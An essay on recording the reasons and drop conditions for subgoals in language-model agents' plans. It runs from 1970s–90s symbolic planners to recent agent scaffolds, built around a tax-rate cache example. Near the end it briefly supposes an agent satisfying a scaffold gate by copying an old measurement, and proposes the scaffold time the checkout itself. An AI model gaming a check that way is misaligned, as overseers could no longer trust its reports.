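For each condition a step depended on, some planning programs of the 1970s recorded which earlier step made it true, so they could look up what any step was for. These programs were symbolic planners, which worked from formal descriptions of actions instead of text. Their records held more than a pointer such as "decided at step 212", which leads to a reason but does not state it.

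### Tate's goal structure

Operations researchers schedule large projects using a network that shows which jobs must come before others. People used to draw up these networks largely by intuition. *Generating Project Networks* (Tate, 1977) describes NONLIN, a planner that helps generate them. NONLIN starts with a single task, such as building a house, and keeps replacing tasks with more detailed ones until only basic jobs are left.

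NONLIN puts one job before another for only two reasons. Either the first job makes something true that the second one needs, or one of the jobs would undo something that another job still needs. To apply this rule, the program keeps a table called the goal structure, which lists each condition that a job depends on and the job or jobs that can make it true. In Tate's house, for example, the painters must finish before anyone sands and varnishes the floors. In simplified form, the entry is:

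```
"painted" must be true at job 5 (varnish floors); job 6 (paint) makes it true
```

The entry records what the painting contributes to the rest of the plan. It also specifies that the paint must stay intact from the painting until the varnishing. If a third job would spoil the paint, NONLIN can move that job before the painting or after the varnishing. Tate observes that this information would be difficult to extract from the plan itself and is also valuable for monitoring the plan while people carry it out.

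The goal structure also separates the purpose of a job from its side effects, so NONLIN protects only the effects that some later job needs. When NOAH, an earlier planner, added a job to prepare for a later one, it protected every effect of the added job. If painting also left the windows open, NOAH would have kept them open until the varnishing, even if another job needed them closed. Tate points out that NOAH could therefore fail to find a plan when one existed.

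Tate's conditions also record who is responsible for meeting them. A carpet layer has to get the carpet to the site, so the planner may add steps for that. The floorboards must be there too, but someone else lays them, so the planner must not add that work to the carpet layer's job. An agent with only the line "cache tax rates locally" has no such record and has to guess how far its job extends.

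### Causal links

*Systematic Nonlinear Planning* (McAllester and Rosenblatt, 1991) adapted Tate's procedure into a simpler algorithm that never examines the same partial plan twice. Planners of this family record the purpose of a step as a causal link, which consists of a step A, a condition p that A makes true, and a step B that needs p. *Basic POCL Planning Algorithm* describes the link as a commitment by the planner about how it will satisfy B's condition. The planner must then keep other steps from undoing p between A and B.

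Suppose that a shop is moving its newsletter to a new mail system, and the plan has three steps:

```
A: export the customer list   --[the file exists]-->                     B
B: import the file            --[customers are in the new system]-->     C
C: send the newsletter        --[the newsletter is out]-->               goal
```

Before anyone starts, a colleague loads the customers into the new system by another route. The condition that C needs is now true without B, so the planner can cut B. The only link from A leads to B, so the planner can cut A too, leaving only C.

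If the planner had lost the link from A to B, it could still cut B, but it would have no record of why A was there. "Export the customer list" sounds sensible, perhaps as a backup, so anyone reading the remaining steps would probably keep it. The shop would then have its customers' details in a file that nobody needs.

Deleting A merely because it has no link could be wrong too, because the shop might need a backup. With complete records, a second link would connect A to that goal, and the planner would keep A after cutting B. Veloso and colleagues require a planner to check, whenever it cuts part of a plan, whether that part also serves another purpose. A planner with a complete set of links can therefore tell when a goal's purpose has lapsed, which is one case in which Cohen and Levesque's agent may drop the goal.

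A symbolic planner can often rebuild a lost link between steps. If the description of step B lists "the file exists" as a condition and the description of step A lists it as an effect, the planner can match them. According to Polyak and Tate, a planner called PRIAR worked out this kind of information only after finishing a plan, then saved it so it could adapt the plan to new problems. When several steps could supply the same condition, matching doesn't show which one the planner relied on.

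### Truth maintenance

A truth maintenance system connects beliefs, including those a plan depends on, in the way that causal links connect steps. In *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, Doyle (1977) described algorithms that record the justifications for a program's beliefs and use them to update the beliefs when the program withdraws an assumption. A justification is a set of other beliefs that together support a belief. A belief can have several justifications, and the program keeps it as long as one of them still holds.

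In a later paper, Doyle notes that these records show what a program computed and from what, so they needn't be limited to beliefs. A plan item can therefore be an entry too. The table shows the method applied by hand to the tax-rate cache, with a few additions, and what happens when the agent learns that the service now responds in 20 ms.

| Entry | Justification | After the new measurement |
|---|---|---|
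| 1. The checkout must finish within 300 ms | The user's request | Stands |
| 2. The checkout waits 400 ms for the tax service | The timing run | Withdrawn |
| 3. A local copy would remove the wait | The agent's assumption | Stands |
| 4. The sales reports need a local database | The user's request | Stands |
| 5. The checkout can't meet its target while it waits for the service | 1 and 2 | Withdrawn |
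| 6. Cache tax rates locally | 3 and 5 | Withdrawn |
| 7. Refresh the cached rates every night | 6 | Withdrawn |
| 8. Install a local database | 6, or else 4 | Stands because of 4 |

Withdrawing entry 2 removes everything that depended only on it. The cache and the nightly refresh both go, even though the entry for the refresh doesn't mention response times. The database stays because the sales reports need it. If the shop had also wanted the cache for outages, entry 6 would have had a second justification and would have stayed too.

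The system keeps the justifications of withdrawn entries. If the service slows to 400 ms again, restoring entry 2 also restores entries 5 to 7, and nobody has to work out the reasons for the cache again.

Doyle's algorithms also keep the beliefs well founded, which means that no group of beliefs can be justified only by each other. Suppose the agent had added a second justification for the cache, that the nightly refresh needs something to refresh. Without this rule, entries 6 and 7 would continue to justify each other after the original reason for both was gone. A plan written in prose can easily contain this kind of circle, for example if it says to keep the cache because the refresh job uses it.

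The program can also follow the justifications in the other direction to find the assumptions behind a belief. For the cache, entry 6 leads to 3 and 5, and 5 leads to 1 and 2. Doyle used this to improve backtracking, in which a program that reaches a dead end goes back to an earlier choice. The justifications let it go straight to an assumption that contributed to the dead end instead of undoing its most recent choice first.

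A truth maintenance system doesn't read logs, though, so another program has to supply each conclusion with its justification and report that the 20 ms measurement contradicts entry 2. The system's conclusions are also only as good as those justifications. If the response time fell to 200 ms, entry 2 would be false, and the system would withdraw the cache. But the call would still take up two-thirds of the checkout's budget, so removing the call might still be worthwhile. A withdrawal means the recorded justification no longer holds, but the agent may still find a better one.

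### Monitors for the chosen plan and its rivals

Prodigy, the planner that Veloso and colleagues used, creates monitors for the facts behind its choices as it makes them. Some monitors track the conditions of the current plan. Others track facts about the plans it rejected, because a change in those facts can make a rejected plan better than the current one, even if the current one still works.

In one of their examples, a helicopter can land in a city only if the weather there is clear. If the plan is to land in Pittsburgh and fog comes in, Prodigy needs another plan. If it rejected Washington, its preferred landing site, only because of the weather there, it also monitors the weather in Washington and may switch if the sky clears.

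Suppose the agent considered requesting the tax rate while the customer is still filling in the order, but rejected this in favor of the cache because the checkout asks for the address last, which leaves no time for the request. If the shop later moves the address to the first page, the rejected idea may be better than the cache. The sentence "the checkout waits 400 ms for the tax service" is still true and still explains why the agent has to do something, but it doesn't show that the choice of the cache is out of date.

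When a monitor detects a change, it can prompt the planner to consider adding steps, cutting steps or switching to another plan. In a military example, the goal is to make a river impassable, so the plan has to include every crossing. If a monitor detects a new bridge, the planner adds a subgoal to destroy it, and if a crossing becomes unusable, the planner cuts the steps for that crossing.

Veloso and colleagues tested the monitors in small experiments that they call preliminary. In one, they gave Prodigy an artificial problem whose plan had up to about 30 steps, and opened a shorter route while it was planning. The monitors let the planner switch to that route and finish sooner, though it saved less time when the change came later because it had already done more of the work. In another, they made a condition of the chosen plan false, and the planner produced a faulty plan without monitors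 and a correct one with them. Checking the monitors took little time in these experiments, but Veloso and colleagues expected that time to matter more with many monitors.

They left open how the planner should decide whether to act on a change. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* explains that this is difficult partly because a failed condition may be temporary. For example, a driver who won't reach a traffic jam for several hours may not need another route. Similarly, a single 20 ms response from the tax service might come from a quiet hour at night, so the agent should time the service under normal load before it cancels the cache.

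### Causes, dependencies and decisions

Polyak and Tate sort the reasons in a plan into three kinds. The table applies them to the cache.

| Kind of rationale | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | What does this step make possible? | The cache gives the checkout the tax rate without a wait. |
| Dependency | What else rests on this choice? | The nightly refresh makes sense only if the shop has a cache. |
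| Decision | Why this option and not another? | The agent chose the cache because the checkout asks for the address last. |

Goal structure and causal links mainly record causal reasons. Polyak and Tate trace the recording of dependencies to a planner that Hayes described in 1975. In their example, a robot has to push two boxes together, and its plan takes it through a door that turns out to be locked. A simple planner would return to an earlier choice and discard all its work since then, including parts unrelated to the door. Hayes's planner kept a graph of which decision had led to which moves. It could trace the blocked move to one decision, remove only what depended on that decision, and find a route through another room. Early work of this kind inspired truth maintenance.

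Before then, planners normally discarded these dependencies while generating a plan. As in a compacted context, all the steps remained, but the program could no longer determine which of them a failed choice affected.

Reasons for decisions had received the least research when Polyak and Tate wrote in 1998. They suggest borrowing a method from engineering design that records each question, the options for answering it, and the criteria for and against each option. For the cache, the question would be how to remove the wait. The options would include the cache and the early request, and the position of the address field would be a criterion against the early request. An alternative-based monitor would have to check that same position.

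They also cite a study in which two people worked out plans together over a microphone. The two never conveyed a plan as just a set of actions, but also stated goals and relevant facts and identified problems with each other's proposals.

### Why these records worked, and what prose lacks

Symbolic planners could use their records because everything in them was formal. In Weld's *An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning* (1994), a planner needs a description of the world, a goal and a list of possible actions, all in a formal language. The condition "painted" is then the same expression wherever it occurs, so a program can check it by matching symbols. An agent's notes are in ordinary language, where "the checkout is too slow", "the tax call takes 400 ms" and "remove the wait" may all concern one problem, and the model has to recognize the connection. Language models are good at that,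 but they can miss a connection that a matching program would have found every time.

These planners also had a description of each action's effects. Most followed an approach from 1971 in which the description lists what the action makes true or false, and the planner assumes that nothing else changes. Its links can therefore be checked to see whether anything still needs a step. A coding agent has no such list for its edits. If someone has since changed the invoice run to read from the cache, removing the cache will break the invoices. A plan that mentions only the checkout won't show this, so the agent has to search the code and run the tests.

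The formal descriptions took a lot of effort because someone had to write them for every field the planner was to work in. Polyak and Tate call acquiring and maintaining this knowledge a highly significant bottleneck. The planners were also reliable only to the extent that the descriptions were correct. A language-model agent can work on a shop's checkout without any of this preparation, so a complete return to formal plans would give up much of what makes the agent useful.

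The records also worked because the program had to consult them. In Prodigy, checking the monitors is a fixed part of the planning cycle. A user can make the checks less frequent, but the planner itself can't skip them. A language model may have a reason in its context and still not act on it, as happened with some of the investment agents that Arike and colleagues tested. Adding a reason to each plan item would restore the written link between them, but the scaffold would still have to make the agent check it.

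## What should a plan item record, and would the agent use it?

To drop the tax-rate cache at the right time, an agent needs a plan item that records more than a task and a status. Several systems for language-model agents now keep a plan outside the conversation. Some record only the order and progress of the work, while others also record reasons. Few experiments have tested whether agents use the reasons.

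### Plans that store order and progress

Beads is an issue tracker for coding agents that keeps tasks in a database inside the project. It links tasks in four ways: one task can block another, be its parent, be related to it, or have come up during work on it. An agent might file the cache task under "get the checkout under 300 ms" and link it to the timing run that prompted it. Those links would survive compaction, but they wouldn't explain why a cache would help. Beads also lists the unblocked tasks for the agent to choose from. If the tax service sped up and the cache was no longer needed, the cache task would stay on that list because nothing would be blocking it.

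*HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) describes agents that play open-world video games. Their working memory holds the active objective, the current subtask, verified progress, unmet requirements and recent failures. Another store holds dependencies between subtasks, taken from runs that the scaffold has verified as successful. In *HyMem* (2026), working memory contains the objective, unresolved gaps and a plan for the next step. HyMem sends difficult reasoning to a separate session and keeps only the result, so, as with Context-Folding, a reason found there is lost unless the result includes it.

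In *SGG-REFLACT* (Jung and Jung, 2026), a planner breaks the task into four subgoals before the agent acts, and the scaffold keeps them at the start of the context throughout the task. At each step, the agent names the subgoal it is working on, writes a sentence about its progress, and then acts. The subgoals briefly describe what to do but not why, and the agent can't revise them during the task.

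### Records that include reasons

OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* describes design documents that Codex writes before a long task and updates as it works. According to Vaughan's *The ExecPlan Pattern* (2026), these documents include a decision log, which gives the rationale, date and author of each change of course, and a section that records unexpected findings with evidence, preferably test output. Together they could hold most of what an agent needs to reconsider the cache. But a step that was in the plan from the beginning might never get a log entry, because it is not a change of course.

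According to OpenAI, a very similar template let Codex work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. Without a comparison, we can't tell how much the decision log contributed. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* keeps the plan in a separate file from status and decisions, and has the agent validate its work after each milestone, though an unnecessary cache could still pass that validation.

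*Lore* (2026) puts reasons in commit messages, the notes that accompany each saved change in the version-control system Git. It adds labelled lines for the constraints behind a decision, the rejected alternatives with reasons, the author's confidence, and what the author did and didn't test. In its example, about expired login tokens, one line lists a 24-hour token lifetime as rejected because it would violate the security policy. Another is a warning to later editors not to narrow the error handling without verifying how the upstream service behaves. An agent can find these lines with standard Git commands after any number of compactions. However, a plan item that the agent hasn't started has no commit in which to record its reason.

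*MUSE* (Jin, Lian and colleagues, 2026) stores lessons from past coding attempts. The entry for a decision describes the operation and the conditions it depends on, and a field called `choice_and_reason` records the agent's choice, its rationale and its effect. Entries in a shared memory also have an evidence status: observed, derived from the task's requirements, or proposed and unverified. Under these categories, the 400 ms wait is observed, but the claim that a local copy would remove it is unverified until the agent has built one.

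The table shows what the cache might look like in each format. The entries are invented.

| Format | Entry for the cache | What the agent would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Beads | "Cache tax rates", under "Checkout under 300 ms", discovered from "Time the checkout" | Why a cache would help |
| Plan of Jung and Jung | "Cache tax rates locally" | The reason and the evidence |
| Decision log described by Vaughan | "12 May, Codex: cache tax rates, because the checkout waits 400 ms for the tax service" | When to drop the cache |
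| *Lore* | "Rejected: request the rate early, because the checkout asks for the address last" | Any entry before the first commit |
| Memory of Jin and colleagues | "Cached the rates because the tax call took longer than the whole budget" | The date of the measurement and who wanted the cache |

### A record for the tax-rate cache

A fuller record would also include the condition for dropping the subgoal. Suppose that the rest of the checkout takes 250 ms, which leaves 50 ms for the tax call. The agent could write:

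```
subgoal:   cache tax rates locally
serves:    get the checkout under 300 ms
reason:    every checkout waits for the tax service;
           a local copy would remove the wait
evidence:  tax call took 400 ms on 12 May, normal load (step 212)
drop if:   the checkout takes under 300 ms without the cache;
           time it again if a tax call takes under 50 ms
set by:    agent
```

The condition has two parts because whether the shop needs the cache depends on the total checkout time, which a log of calls to the tax service doesn't contain. The 50 ms figure gives the agent something to recognize in the log. The figure will be wrong if the rest of the checkout gets faster or slower, so it should only prompt a new measurement. Vaughan recommends writing acceptance criteria as observable outcomes, such as a web page that loads correctly, instead of properties of the code. The same advice suits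 a drop condition, because the agent has to be able to check it.

A drop condition is different from a completion criterion. The most accurate compactions in *You don't need long context* included a list of requirements for considering the task complete. For the cache, the agent could use such a list to check whether it had finished building, which is Cohen and Levesque's condition that the goal is achieved. The drop condition covers the case in which the reason for the goal no longer holds. With only completion criteria, the agent could keep building a cache that was no longer needed.

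Now suppose the scaffold compacts the history when the cache is half built. The summary includes "next: finish the tax-rate cache", and the scaffold adds the record unchanged after the summary. Two days later, the agent reads a log in which a tax call takes 20 ms. This is under 50 ms, so it times the whole checkout without the cache, under normal load, and gets 270 ms. The condition for dropping the cache is met. The agent set the subgoal itself, so it can stop without asking anyone. It removes the half-built code and adds a line to the record:

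```
status:    dropped 14 May; checkout takes 270 ms without the cache,
           normal load (step 1130)
```

If the shop's owner had ordered the cache, the agent would report the measurement and let the owner decide. If the owner had also mentioned that the tax service will start charging for lookups in January, the record would need to list the charge as a second reason, with its own drop condition. The agent should then keep the cache as long as either reason holds, as a truth maintenance system would.

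The agent should keep the record after dropping the subgoal, in case the tax service slows down again. The record also explains why a task on the list was never finished. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses judge models to grade agents, and one of its criteria includes completing every task the agent set itself. A judge that applied this criterion literally would penalize the agent for dropping the cache. With the status line, it could at least distinguish a deliberate decision from an oversight.

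### Where to keep the record and when to reread it

If the record is part of the history, the compactor can shorten it like any other text, and might keep only the subgoal. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping an original, append-only log and building the agent's working memory from it as a separate store. Each item in that store should include its source. If an error gets into the working memory, the system can rebuild it from the log, but material lost from an only copy can't be recovered. In the cache record, "step 212" links back to the original measurement.

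Storing the record in a file doesn't ensure that the agent will read it. *You don't need long context* distinguishes between information that has to be in the context and information that the agent can retrieve when it needs it. The full timing results can stay in the file, because an agent that doubts the cache can look them up. The reason and the drop condition should be in the context, because the agent uses them to decide when to look.

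The scaffold could add the record to the context after each compaction and show it again whenever the agent starts or resumes work on the item. A program can easily detect both events. It would have more trouble recognizing when a new tool output is relevant to an old reason, because the log may not mention the cache.

Jin and colleagues' retrieval method could help with this. After certain tool calls, it searches the stored lessons for matches to the agent's latest message, the tool's input and its output. A model reads up to four candidates, selects at most one, and writes a note of no more than 100 words about what to check. In the shop, the log entry might bring up the cache record with the note "The tax call now takes 20 ms. Time the checkout without the cache before you continue." Jin and colleagues used the method to carry lessons from earlier tasks to new ones and did not test it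 on plan items after compaction.

*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) splits the agent into a planner, which sets a subgoal, and an actor, which carries it out. After each action, the actor checks whether its observation still supports the subgoal. Its prompt also instructs it to compare the subgoal's premises with what it observes and to ask the planner to reconsider if a premise appears false. These instructions are close to what the cache example requires, but the actor can only check premises it can identify. Given only "cache tax rates locally", it would have to guess that the response time was one of the subgoal's premises.

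### Does a written plan change what the agent does?

Jung and Jung tested whether an agent benefits from having a plan in its context or only from being told to use it. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 211 simulated science tasks under three conditions. In all three, the agent wrote a short reflection before each action.

| Version | Tasks solved | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No plan; the agent reflects on the overall goal | 25.6% | 41.5% |
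| Plan in the context; the agent still reflects on the overall goal | 27.5% | 44.8% |
| Plan in the context; the agent reflects on its current subgoal | 33.6% | 48.7% |

Adding the plan raised the success rate by 1.9 points, and telling the agent to reflect on its current subgoal raised it by another 6.1. Recording a reason for each subgoal might likewise make little difference unless the agent has to consult it. These gains are only about 4 and 13 tasks, though, and if the runs were independent samples, the 95% margin of error for the second gain would be about ±9 points. The full method solved more tasks than reflection on the overall goal in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, so the evidence that the method helps is stronger than the evidence that the instruction to reflect on the current subgoal accounts for most of the benefit.

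The same experiments suggest that a prominent plan can do harm. The planner always produced four subgoals, but one type of task, about the lifespans of animals, needed only two ordered actions. The agent solved 53.3% of these tasks with the plan and 66.7% without it. Jung and Jung think the planner divided the tasks into too many steps. The ten task types averaged only about 21 tasks each, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, an agent that must focus on its subgoals at every step may be slower to abandon one it doesn't need, especially if the plan gives no reasons and the agent can't change it.

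Jin and colleagues found a similar difference between supplying a record and directing the agent's attention to it. In one version of their system, the scaffold inserted the stored record most similar to the agent's current work. In the full version, a model chose whether to insert a record and wrote a note about what to check. Both versions also gave the agent general lessons and examples of similar problems at the start. The figures are the percentages of tasks solved correctly.

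| Benchmark | No memory | Most similar record | Selected record with a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDEAgent-Bench (equation solvers) | 44.8% | 90.7% | 92.2% |
| KernelBenchX (code for graphics processors) | 57.4% | 66.4% | 79.5% |
| KernelGenBench-MS (code for graphics processors) | 44.3% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| SWE-bench Science (repairs to scientific software) | 29.8% | 32.1% | 40.5% |

On SWE-bench Science, memory helped very little until the model selected records and added notes, and the further gain was only seven tasks out of 84. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of choosing a better record from the effect of the note. Both versions included the stored reasons, so it also doesn't show whether those reasons mattered.

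No published ablation, an experiment that removes one component and leaves the rest unchanged, seems to have deleted only the reasons from plan items. Jin and colleagues removed whole levels of memory and the model that selects records, but never the reasons alone. Jung and Jung's plans did not include reasons.

*You don't need long context* compared several kinds of compaction, but it doesn't provide this evidence because it gives no figures for the comparison and doesn't separate reasons from the other information kept. The best compactions were briefs for the remaining work, not histories of what the agent had done. They kept the task nearly word for word, along with the agent's intentions, plan and completion criteria. A compactor might leave a reason out of such a brief because the reason looks like history. The paper also notes that when a user is steering the agent, a compaction must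 preserve information for requests the user hasn't made yet. Its tests mostly involved autonomous work, where reasons are less likely to be needed.

Some evidence suggests that recording reasons beside decisions helps people. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who used agents for research, and all of them had trouble recovering what an agent had decided and why. One used a file of research objectives that the agent had to consult at every review. Another had built a task graph for tracing each task back to its original specification. The team then built an interface that shows which directions an agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with the reasons. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one long run with it and another with an ordinary chat interface. They reported that the new interface made the agent's decisions clearer and the work less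 demanding, even though both interfaces included the full transcript. These are people's own ratings of an interface with many other features, so they are only weak evidence about what an agent would do with a reason.

The strongest result for any record kept outside the summary is still that Wang and colleagues' register of users' constraints increased compliance. A constraint such as "use metric units" states what the agent should do, but to use a reason, the agent has to compare it with a new fact and work out what follows.

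### The cost of writing reasons

People often fail to write down their reasons, even when others expect them to. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) cites a study by Imtiaz and colleagues in which about 44% of commit messages left out either what the change was or why the programmer made it. It also cites evidence that a missing rationale makes defects more likely and makes reviewers less likely to accept the change. But careful programmers may be better at both explaining and testing their code, so the missing explanation may not cause the defects.

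Designers have a reason to avoid recording the reasoning behind a design, known as design rationale, partly because they do the writing while the benefit goes to whoever maintains the design later. Software teams try to reduce the effort with architecture decision records, short documents that each cover one decision. An agent has a better incentive to keep such records because it writes quickly and may be the one that needs them after the next compaction.

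The main drawback of these records for an agent is the context space they take up. The cache record is roughly 100 tokens long, so 50 like it would take about 5,000 tokens. That is easy to fit in a context of several hundred thousand tokens, but too much for one of 16,000, where it would fill almost a third of the space. In *You don't need long context*, the success rate of Qwen 3 Coder Next on SWE-bench Verified fell from 53.0% to 3.6% with a 16,000-token limit, mostly because its verbose runs left little room for progress between compactions. To save space, the scaffold could show only the current item's record in full and shorten the others to a reason and a drop condition.

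Many items don't need a record. An agent rarely has to know why it should run the tests, for example. Records make sense for subgoals that take a lot of work, depend on facts that may change, or have a reason that would be hard to guess. The agent might misjudge which subgoals these are, but the scaffold could require a record for any item the agent expects to take more than an hour.

### Stale and false reasons

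A record can contain a reason that is no longer true. An agent that resumes the work a week later can tell from the date in the record that the measurement is old. It can't tell whether the response time has changed, so it has to measure the response time again before doing much more work.

Someone also has to update the records. When Jin and colleagues build their shared memory, a model can add, replace or retire entries, but it must give evidence for each change. They froze the memory before testing and left continual updates and the retirement of outdated lessons to future work. It is therefore unknown how well an agent would keep its records current over a task of several days.

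A false reason can be more harmful than a stale one, because it makes a bad subgoal look well considered. If the 400 ms came from a single call just after a restart, the agent would still have a specific figure, a date and a clear explanation after compaction, and might not question them. The mistake would be easier to spot if the entry recorded that the figure came from one call just after a restart, which is weak evidence, and included the step number so that the agent or a reviewer could check the original output.

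Jin and colleagues describe a case where storing evidence alongside advice helped. The task was to convert numbers to a compact 8-bit format. The record contained a lesson from an earlier attempt, which described one way to encode the numbers. It also contained the code from that attempt, which used a different conversion, and noted that the code had failed to compile. The agent used the encoding from the lesson and passed all 32 tests, while the agent without memory passed none. This is one example, and the record helped because it showed that the failed code had not used the encoding described in the lesson.

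An agent, like a compactor, may invent a reason because the form has a space for one, so the form should accept "unknown". The risk is lower if the agent writes the record when it makes the decision, while the evidence is still in its context.

### Reasons in the context that go unused

The most serious objection to these records is that a model can ignore a reason in its context, as some of Arike and colleagues' investment agents did. The inbox agent also sometimes ignored a restated instruction, so better wording may not solve this.

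The scaffold can make the check harder to skip. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an advisory review, which can reject work without stopping it, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what the system can do next. A note to consider whether the cache is still needed is advisory. To turn the check into a gate, the scaffold could block further edits to the cache after a compaction until the agent enters a new measurement of the checkout time.

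An agent could satisfy this gate by copying an old number. To prevent that, the scaffold could run the timing command itself and compare the result with the limit in the record. If the checkout took under 300 ms without the cache, the scaffold would block the work and prompt the agent to revise its plan. This resembles the monitors in Prodigy, with the agent writing the condition and an ordinary program checking it.

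Each check in a gate like this delays the work, and a badly written condition could block a subgoal that the shop still needs. Gates also cover only the conditions that a command can test. The scaffold can time the checkout, but it can't run a command to find out whether the owner has negotiated a new contract without the January fee, so the record would have to name the owner as the person to ask.
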